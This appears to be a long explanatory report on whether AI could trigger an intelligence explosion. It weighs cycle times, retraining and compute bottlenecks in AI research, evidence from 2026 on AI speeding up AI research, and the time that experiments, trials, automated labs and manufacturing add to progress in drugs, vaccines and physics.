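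The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the model works with much slower growth in speed than this. If the tenth generation of machines were 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast, the generation times would still add up to a finite total. The total would be infinite if the tenth were only ten times as fast and the hundredth only 100 times as fast.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 64 times as fast as they were at the start. There is no longer a singularity, but speed now doubles twelve times a year, which multiplies it by a factor of 4,096 each year. After one more year, computers are about 262,000 times as fast as at the start.

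The table applies the same timetable to software, with various minimum cycle times. Davidson and colleagues' central estimate is that software efficiency could double 43 more times before reaching its ceiling. The last column shows how long that would take if every cycle doubled efficiency, even near the ceiling.

| Shortest possible cycle | Growth per year once cycles reach it | Time for 43 doublings |
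|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 44 years |
| 6 months | 4 times | 23.5 years |
| 3 months | 16 times | 13.5 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 7 years |
| 1 week | 4.5 million billion times | 4.7 years |
| None | No limit | 4 years |

A minimum cycle time therefore doesn't by itself make progress slow. Compared with having no minimum, a one-week minimum adds only about eight months to the total time, while a one-year minimum makes the total eleven times as long.

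The gain per cycle matters as much as the cycle's length. If each monthly cycle improved software by 1% instead of doubling it, a year of cycles would improve it by only about 13%. If each cycle added a fixed amount, growth would be linear.

### Ord's phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that each cycle would multiply capability by a constant factor, in which case an explosion might go through four phases:

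1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research. Generation times fall towards machine speeds, so the growth rate itself rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. AI does all the research and generation times stop falling. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than at the start.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

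The sequence has both a minimum generation time and a ceiling. Growth stops accelerating once generation time reaches its minimum, but it continues at full speed until it nears the ceiling.

Ord notes that progress could stall before AI reaches the highest intelligence that physics allows, because of the kind of algorithm or chip in use, a lack of training data, or some weakness in the AI system that started the process.

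He also warns that a measure of capability can go to infinity without anything infinite happening. For example, the average time between an AI system's mistakes becomes infinite when it reaches 100% reliability on certain tasks, but the system may still be unable to do others.

Progress could be dangerously fast without exploding in the mathematical sense. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human pace. Ord suggests that companies might have to report their generation times, since these help show how far growth can accelerate.

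### How long the cycles take now

Ord estimates that the cycles that could improve AI range from seconds to decades. A model can redesign its own scaffold (the program that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds. Designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. EUV took more than thirty years to go from the first laboratory images in the mid-1980s to volume production in about 2019.

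Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts training at about three months and the time between releases of leading models at one to two years. Companies now also release smaller upgrades every few months. The chip figures in the table are typical of the industry.

| Cycle | Usual length | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
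| Redesigning a scaffold | Seconds | Running the model |
| Training a leading AI model | About 3 months | Computing |
| Developing a major new model | 1 to 2 years | Research, experiments and training |
| Processing a wafer of advanced chips | 3 to 5 months | Hundreds of steps in sequence, and queues between machines |
| Designing a new generation of AI chips | 1 to 2 years | Design, trial production and testing |
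| Introducing a new manufacturing process | 2 to 3 years | Experiments in the factory |
| Replacing EUV lithography | Decades | Research, new machines and new suppliers |

The shortest cycles are probably not enough for an explosion. Ord expects a model that keeps redesigning its scaffold to run out of improvements soon, because the model itself stays the same. If better software is enough for an explosion, the longest cycles, such as making wafers, don't limit the pace. At one doubling a month, software would improve 8- to 32-fold while a batch of wafers went through the factory. But if each software improvement needs new chips before it is useful, the whole process has to wait for the factory.

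Faster thinking could shorten chip design, but it wouldn't speed up the chemical and optical steps on a wafer. Some of the three to five months of manufacturing is queueing, which manufacturers can reduce, and they already move urgent wafers ahead of others. Even without queues, the steps would still have to happen one after another.

### What retraining adds to the cycle

Training is easier to speed up because better software shortens it directly. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to produce a model of the same quality, a company can train that model in half the time on the same chips. Fewer than seven doublings of efficiency would cut a 100-day run to one day. The company has to give up the smarter model it could have trained with those gains.

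In work for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson estimated how much this trade-off slows acceleration. His median estimate is that, once AI does all AI research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to r = 1.2. If training has to speed up by the same factor as research, a sixth doubling is needed to shorten the training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The 20% figure assumes that companies have been shortening their runs gradually as progress sped up.

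The delay is longer if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes months. Davidson modelled this case with software that initially doubles roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as when he wrote. The table shows how many months software takes to go to infinity in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
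|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or AI systems can improve a great deal without retraining, for example through better scaffolds or by running more efficiently.

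The final burst of growth in Davidson's model isn't realistic, because the model treats training as a continuous process with no minimum length. Ord proved that separate training runs can't produce infinite growth if each has a minimum length. But the minimum matters only once runs have become very short. Months have already passed by then, and the minimum adds little to that time.

Davidson's estimate of a 20% delay assumes that research stops during training, but companies can look for the next improvement while the current model trains, which would reduce the delay.

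### Substitutes and complements in AI research

Finding improvements may be harder to speed up than training. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments that need chips, and even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to share a limited number of them. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

Thinking can substitute for computing if better-designed experiments can give the same information with fewer or smaller runs. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test, the two are complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other.

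Economists describe the relationship with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. A value above 1 means that the inputs are substitutes, and a value below 1 means that they are complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort that the two inputs produce together:

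research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is computing power for research, L is the amount of thinking, and γ is the weight on computing. When σ is below 1, research effort has a maximum for any fixed K, however large L becomes. The table shows how much faster research would go with today's computing power and far more thinking, if both inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 1,000 times as much thinking | 100,000 times as much | Unlimited thinking |
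|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 66 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 316 times | No maximum |

The row for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law with half the work accelerated. Increasing σ from 0.5 to 0.91 raises the maximum speed more than 500-fold, so a rough estimate of σ doesn't help much to predict how fast AI research could go.

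### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected wages, staff numbers, computing prices and estimates of computing use between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They examined how the amount of computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

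The first version of the estimate gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that computing and thinking are strong substitutes. The second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

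The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper, while the largest models grew so quickly that experiments of nearly their size became more expensive relative to wages. As computing got cheaper, companies used so much more of it that it took up a growing share of their research spending, which is what we would expect if it could substitute for researchers. But companies also spent a growing share of their budgets on large experiments even as these became more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

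In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software intelligence explosion could happen if σ is above 1, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require research to become so much easier as software improves that human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and their data are weak. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates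 of σ would be unaffected. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu say the second could be badly wrong.

### Davidson's case that computing power won't block an explosion

Other industries suggest that computing power would be a serious bottleneck. One study of American manufacturing put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives several reasons to expect less of a bottleneck in AI:

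- Estimates from other industries come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied perhaps twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more.
- Those estimates measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could also be smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.
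- Companies can reorganise their work to use a plentiful input well. This takes people years, but fast AI systems might do it in days or weeks.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.
- AI could improve by several routes, such as small experiments, better scaffolds or better data, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

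A sceptic can reply that the experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms don't let a company run more experiments of that size. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. Yet he sees no slowdown in algorithmic progress.

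His answer shows that progress didn't need a growing number of large experiments, but not that it would continue if experiments stopped getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models. They give an extreme illustration in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms, T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further achieves nothing. Training compute would then limit progress, and running smaller experiments wouldn't remove that limit.

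Davidson doesn't rule out a bottleneck either. He thinks σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1. As the table shows, values in this range make only a moderate difference with 1,000 times as much thinking but a very large one with 100,000 times as much. Limited computing power would then be unlikely to stop an explosion early on but could well stop it later. Even with this constraint, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

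A shortage of training data may also slow the loop, as may tasks that only people can do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems better than people would have to produce their own high-quality training data, because no human examples would be good enough, and that this would slow an explosion without stopping it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways AI can improve: it can do more work per chip, or it can take over some of the tasks that still need people. Research needs every kind of task in that model, so gains in work per chip help less and less while people still have to do some of the tasks.

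### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the whole loop. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. Their test is a product of three numbers, which has to be greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

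The return to research is estimated at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. At that return, research effort has to rise by 1% for every 1% improvement in algorithms to keep the pace of improvement steady. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, so each full point has to raise research effort by about 15% to keep the pace steady.

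Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold for a self-sustaining loop with reports from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, so the loop was not yet sustaining itself. They add that the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but that the effect per point is probably increasing.

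Their conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs. The staff who later told METR that they were about 12 times as productive used a more capable internal model. A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would be 15.5% per point, just above the threshold, but the newer model probably scores higher, which would spread the gain over more points and lower the figure.

Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third, as one estimate of its share of training costs suggests, even a twelvefold gain raises research effort by only about 5% per point. Some estimates of algorithmic progress, however, are much higher than threefold a year. At tenfold a year, with research effort still growing threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%.

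A result above the threshold wouldn't prove that acceleration would last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress. For example, if a program already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, optimising it can at most double its speed. Ord argues more broadly that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the strength of the feedback may change later.

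The acceleration METR found at Anthropic shows that AI can speed up the loop, but not that the loop sustains itself, because a single lasting increase in researchers' productivity could also make progress about twice as fast for a time. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

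Some critics credit computing power with more of the progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing faster than its models' capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because companies use computing power for experiments as well as training, and training compute can grow rapidly without its growth rate rising. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the doubled pace understates AI's contribution. Linch reasons that AI speeds up the research work but doesn't directly supply more chips or data, so the work must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. In the formula for research effort, with equal weights and σ between 0.71 and 1, doubling the pace takes four to five times as much thinking. This supports Linch's point, but it also means that limited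 computing power is already offsetting much of the gain.

Forecasts still differ widely. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that each improvement would take more computing power and money than the last, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's findings have weakened the third argument more than the other two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and then to make so much progress in one year that it equals the best human experts in every field by 2030.

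Patel bases this partly on mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving very hard problems in 2026, and he thinks AI research is similar. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea improves it.

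## How much experiment time intelligence can save

Outside AI research, a test may involve growing cells, waiting for telescope time or treating patients for a year. Kelly objected to "thinkism" because he thought intelligence can't speed up such tests. How far he is right depends on why a given test is slow.

### Three causes of delay

Some experiments are slow because they depend on natural processes that take time, such as cell division, corrosion or ageing. For example, zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, cleared some patients' skin by week 4 of its trials, according to its developer, Takeda. About 70% had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, and the results were still improving after week 24.

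Other experiments are delayed because equipment is scarce. For the James Webb Space Telescope's fourth year of observations, astronomers requested about nine times as many hours as were available. A second telescope would shorten that wait, but adding clinics to a medical study wouldn't shorten the time skin takes to heal.

The remaining delays come from waiting for permission. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites average times of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. It also cites a case in which peer review of a finished paper took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on each round.

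It isn't always obvious whether a process is slow because of the material or the method. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated laboratory that reportedly cut the time for sintering, in which heat fuses a powder into a solid, from two to six hours down to ten minutes. The long wait came from the method, although it had looked like a property of the material.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on experiments

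Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. They discuss one objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website, where they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

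They accept that very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results. But they argue that thinking can also shorten the hour in the shop, in several ways:

- Existing observations may already contain the answer.
- There may be a quicker test that is just as reliable, or many quick and unreliable tests that are reliable together.
- One complicated experiment can replace several simple ones if someone can untangle the results.
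- Better tools can speed up the work. One bacterium could carry the genes for many drugs, for example, so that a laboratory wouldn't have to make each drug separately.
- Engineers can build a device that works whichever theory is true, and skip the test.

In a Stanford project, AI agents catalogued about 50,000 past clinical trials in less than a week, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*. From these existing data, the project found that drugs aimed at genes that are active mainly in particular cell types and behave like an on-off switch were 48% more likely to reach the market than drugs with broader targets. This is a correlation, and the researchers stress that the findings still need laboratory and clinical tests.

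Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This shows how much time better methods can save, but those methods took years to develop.

The boldest example in *If Anyone Builds It* is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested the theory on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the book argues that careful thinkers could already tell it was right because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Reasoning from old data had earlier failed on the same problem. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and observers soon found Neptune. He later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by predicting a planet called Vulcan,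 which doesn't exist. Einstein's explanation deserved more trust because it gave the right figure with nothing to adjust, whereas Le Verrier could choose Vulcan's mass and orbit to fit. A better reasoner might have noticed this difference, but only after thinking of Einstein's theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much time all this would save, but they conclude that the need for experiments is probably a much weaker constraint than it seems.

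### How much the incompressible part matters

The ten-year project discussed earlier has seven years of thinking and three years of building and testing. By Amdahl's law, thinking 1,000 times faster makes the project about 3.3 times faster. If building and testing also took a tenth as long, the project would take less than four months, a speed-up of about 33 times.

That assumes all three years can shrink. The table shows what happens if some of the waiting can't, with thinking 1,000 times faster throughout.

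| Part of the three years that can't shrink | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 270 |
| 1 month | 26 | 84 |
| 6 months | 13 | 19 |
| 1 year | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| 2 years | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| All 3 years | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If a year of waiting is unavoidable, better laboratories soon add little speed. Making everything except the wait ten times faster again raises the overall speed-up only from 8.3 times to 9.7 times.

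Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a three-year biomedical project. They assume 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological processes that can't be sped up. In their most optimistic scenario, future AI does the mental work 100 times faster and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster. The project then takes 3.6 months, including the three fixed months. This is a tenfold speed-up, the same as Amodei's estimate for biology. Without the fixed months, the speed-up would be fiftyfold.

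These factors come from the upper end of 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications, some of which rest on companies' own claims. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers consulted thought a factor of 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. One recalled a project that had to measure an effect three months after treatment.

### Simulation

Simulation can replace an experiment when researchers know the relevant laws and can calculate what follows from them. For example, physicists understand well the forces that determine how tightly a molecule binds to a known protein. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

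Simulating a whole patient is much harder. *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story published by KSL in October 2026, reports that some AI simulations of clinical trials take a month or less, while real trials take years. The company BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were right. The timing makes this a fair test, but six trials is a small sample. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time.

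The wrong forecast was for pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers the blood level of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. The simulation predicted success, but the drug didn't reduce major heart attacks and strokes. Nobody knew beforehand whether lowering lipoprotein(a) would prevent them, which was why the trial was run. A simulation can't supply a mechanism that nobody has discovered, because it only works out the consequences of the mechanisms its makers put into it.

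Chaos limits prediction even when the laws are known. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements might never extend detailed weather forecasts much beyond two weeks. Errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so each refinement of the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before, and these gains add up to a finite total. But simulations can still predict averages. An engineer calculating the drag on a wing doesn't need to know where each eddy will be, so chaos is probably less of an obstacle to technology than to forecasting.

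### Running experiments in parallel

Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, so the system was about 40 times faster. If every batch was full, the system ran 43 batches of about four and a half hours each. That is roughly half a working day, so the individual experiments were apparently no quicker than before. The gain came from running 16 at once and running overnight.

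*The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports a larger search, for a catalyst that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. The team could test 30 catalysts in two hours and chose them with help from a machine-learning model that chemists could correct. The search took five weeks instead of an estimated 60, a 12-fold speedup, but nobody ran the slower search to check the estimate.

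Parallel testing needs enough equipment, and it doesn't help with experiments that have to follow one another.

### Early indicators

Researchers can also save time by measuring something that predicts the final outcome. In work published in 2020, for example, a team from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Toyota Research Institute used data from batteries' first 100 charging cycles to predict how long they would last. This helped the team compare 224 ways of charging the batteries in 16 days instead of more than 500 days.

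Medicine has had mixed results with quicker measurements. Cancer researchers often measure how long a drug keeps a tumour from growing, because finding out whether it extends patients' lives takes more time. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the drug ivonescimab delayed the progression of lung cancer longer than the established drug Keytruda when each was combined with chemotherapy. It is not yet clear whether ivonescimab also extends survival. Earlier in November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had rejected it for a different group of lung cancer patients because a trial hadn't shown that they lived longer, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*.

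Pelacarsen also shows that an early indicator can mislead, since the drug improved the blood marker without preventing heart attacks. Once researchers have checked an indicator against final outcomes, they can use it to evaluate later drugs, but it may not predict outcomes for a drug that works in a new way.

The candidate indicators for ageing are "ageing clocks", models that estimate biological age from blood proteins. NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging* describes a reanalysis of blood samples from 42 patients in a 12-week trial of the lung drug rentosertib. Predicted age fell by about 2.6 to 6.2 years on six clocks. The effect was strongest around the fourth week, so it may reflect a temporary change in blood proteins. The patients were also ill, and researchers disagree about whether such clocks predict long-term health.

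### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared such programs with another way of choosing experiments. At the median, the program reached its target with a sixth as many experiments. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 100, and it tended to grow with the number of variables.

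Most of these studies compared the program with choosing experiments at random, and many replayed old data instead of running new experiments. The advantage over people can be smaller. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed ten. A harder test, with ten variables, compared a program with 50 expert chemists. The chemists did better in the first five experiments, but the program overtook them by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Adesiji and colleagues count experiments rather than hours, so the time saved also depends on how many experiments can run at once.

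In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, about 200 a day. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system cut the cost of making a test protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method and raised the yield by 27%. The experiments used protein-making machinery extracted from cells, so nobody had to wait for living cells to grow. These figures don't show how long people would have taken, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant.

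Ordinary logistics can offset much of the time that intelligence saves. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an AI-guided protein engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. Its developers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

### The first mRNA vaccines

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how long development can take even when design is almost instant. The vaccine contains mRNA, a molecule that cells use to make one of the virus's proteins. According to Gigafact, Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finalised its design two days later, completed the first batch on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February. The FDA then accepted the application for a trial, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.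 FDA advisers recommended the vaccine on 17 December, according to 2 Minute Medicine, and Health Desk's *What do we know about the Moderna vaccine so far?* dates the US emergency authorisation to the next day.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Reasons for the time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | Mostly thinking |
| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | Logistical: manufacturing |
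| Checking the batch | 7–24 February | 17 | Biological: a standard sterility test gives microbes 14 days to grow. Regulatory: safety rules require such checks |
| Preparing the first trial | 24 February–16 March | 21 | Logistical: delivery and recruitment. Regulatory: FDA review |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Biological: 28 days between doses, then about 14 for the immune response. Logistical: recruitment, analysis and preparing the large trial |
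| Large trial | 27 July–30 November | 126 | Biological: the same 42 days, and waiting for infections. Logistical: enrolling 30,000 people. Regulatory: two months of follow-up |
| Final review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | Regulatory |

The whole process took 342 days. A perfect designer would have saved at most two of them.

The other stages could have been shorter. Two 42-day rounds of testing and a 14-day sterility test take 98 days. If everything else had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived about three and a half times sooner. Amodei has suggested two months would have been enough. That would allow only one round of testing and the sterility test, which together take 56 days, and a few days for everything else.

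The wait for infections could have been shorter. The efficacy result came from 196 people who caught COVID-19, 185 of them in the placebo group. With ten times as many participants, the same number of cases would have appeared in roughly a tenth of the time. Researchers could also have deliberately infected a small number of volunteers, but they would have had to weigh the ethics as well as the science.

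Counting from January 2020 also leaves out earlier work. Moderna had tested other mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials since December 2015. After authorisation, the vaccines still had to reach people. The Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2023) shows that people worldwide had received 100 million doses of all COVID-19 vaccines by 31 January 2021 and a billion by 24 April, more than 15 months after the sequence came out.

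### AI-designed drugs in trials

By November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with a decision due in early 2027. RTTNews' *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026) reports that, in a direct comparison, more than 2.5 times as many patients had completely clear skin at week 16 on zasocitinib as on an approved drug of the same type. But Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so approval would come about seven years later. Nimbus's head of research also rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

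Rentosertib has a better claim to the label, because AI methods chose both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to naming a drug candidate, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as typical. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure, which comes from the industry itself. Even if the figure is right, AI saved at most three and a half years. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Cutting three and a half years from 15 would make the whole process about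 1.3 times faster.

Rentosertib went through a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a later trial in which 71 patients, in four groups, took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit. One began in September 2026 and will treat about 320 patients for a year each, with main results due around October 2029. The biological part, each patient's treatment, takes one of those three years, and much of the rest presumably goes on finding patients and analysing the results.

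Finding patients for a trial can be very slow. Generate Biomedicines is testing an AI-optimised asthma antibody in two trials with 1,572 planned participants. The first participant received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolment in the first half of 2028, which is a rate of 12 to 15 people a week. Moderna's large COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 2,400 a week during the pandemic.

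AI could also save time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Phase 2 trials are the first to test whether a drug works. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance beyond phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. If that difference held up, a company would need an average of 2.2 phase 2 trials for each success instead of 3.4. But the data are limited, and Bilodeau notes that the better results of AI drugs in early safety trials might not last. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS didn't get past an early trial.

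Faster prediction of protein shapes hasn't removed the delay either. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, has raised at least $7.7 billion but hasn't yet started testing a drug in people, according to BioSpace.

### From mathematics to particle physics

Intelligence can save much more time in some fields than in others. A mathematical proof needs no experiment, so faster thinking speeds up nearly all of the work. Most software is quick to test because a program can run thousands of times in a day, although programs that control cars or train large AI models take longer to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) similarly contrasts biology, where progress depends on the laboratory, with mathematics and much of physics, where people can often evaluate ideas without touching the physical world.

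In chemistry and materials science, many tests take minutes or hours, and automated laboratories can run them in parallel. Speed-ups of ten times or more seem realistic, at least for finding a promising material. Showing that it will resist corrosion for thirty years is harder. Engineers can speed up the damage with heat or salt, but they have to know that the same kind of damage occurs in normal use.

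Medical trials have longer fixed waits, which vary by disease. A vaccine trial can show protection within weeks if infections are common, a psoriasis trial shows a response within months, and a trial of a drug against ageing might need decades. Thinking can reduce the number of failed attempts, but not the time a successful treatment takes to show its effect.

In particle physics, construction causes much of the delay. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, recorded its first collisions in 2009 and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Physicists spent most of the last three years tuning the machine and collecting enough collisions, which a more intense beam would have produced sooner. Better analysis can extract more information from past collisions, but it can't reveal a particle too heavy for the machine to produce.

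Space missions also need time to travel. NASA's Europa Clipper left for Jupiter in October 2024 and should arrive in April 2030. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers respond to such delays by planning carefully and fitting as many experiments as they can into each probe. Faster minds could plan even better and perhaps design faster rockets, but someone would still have to build them.

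## How fast factories and robots could build more of themselves

New rockets, laboratories and chips have to be built, and production currently expands slowly. According to *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), the number of robots in the world last doubled in about six years, which is growth of about 12% a year. Robots today need people to build them, install them and supply their parts. If robots could do all of that work, including mining the metal and building the power stations, a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Growth would then depend on how long the whole system of mines, factories and power stations takes to build a copy of itself.

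### Build times and queues

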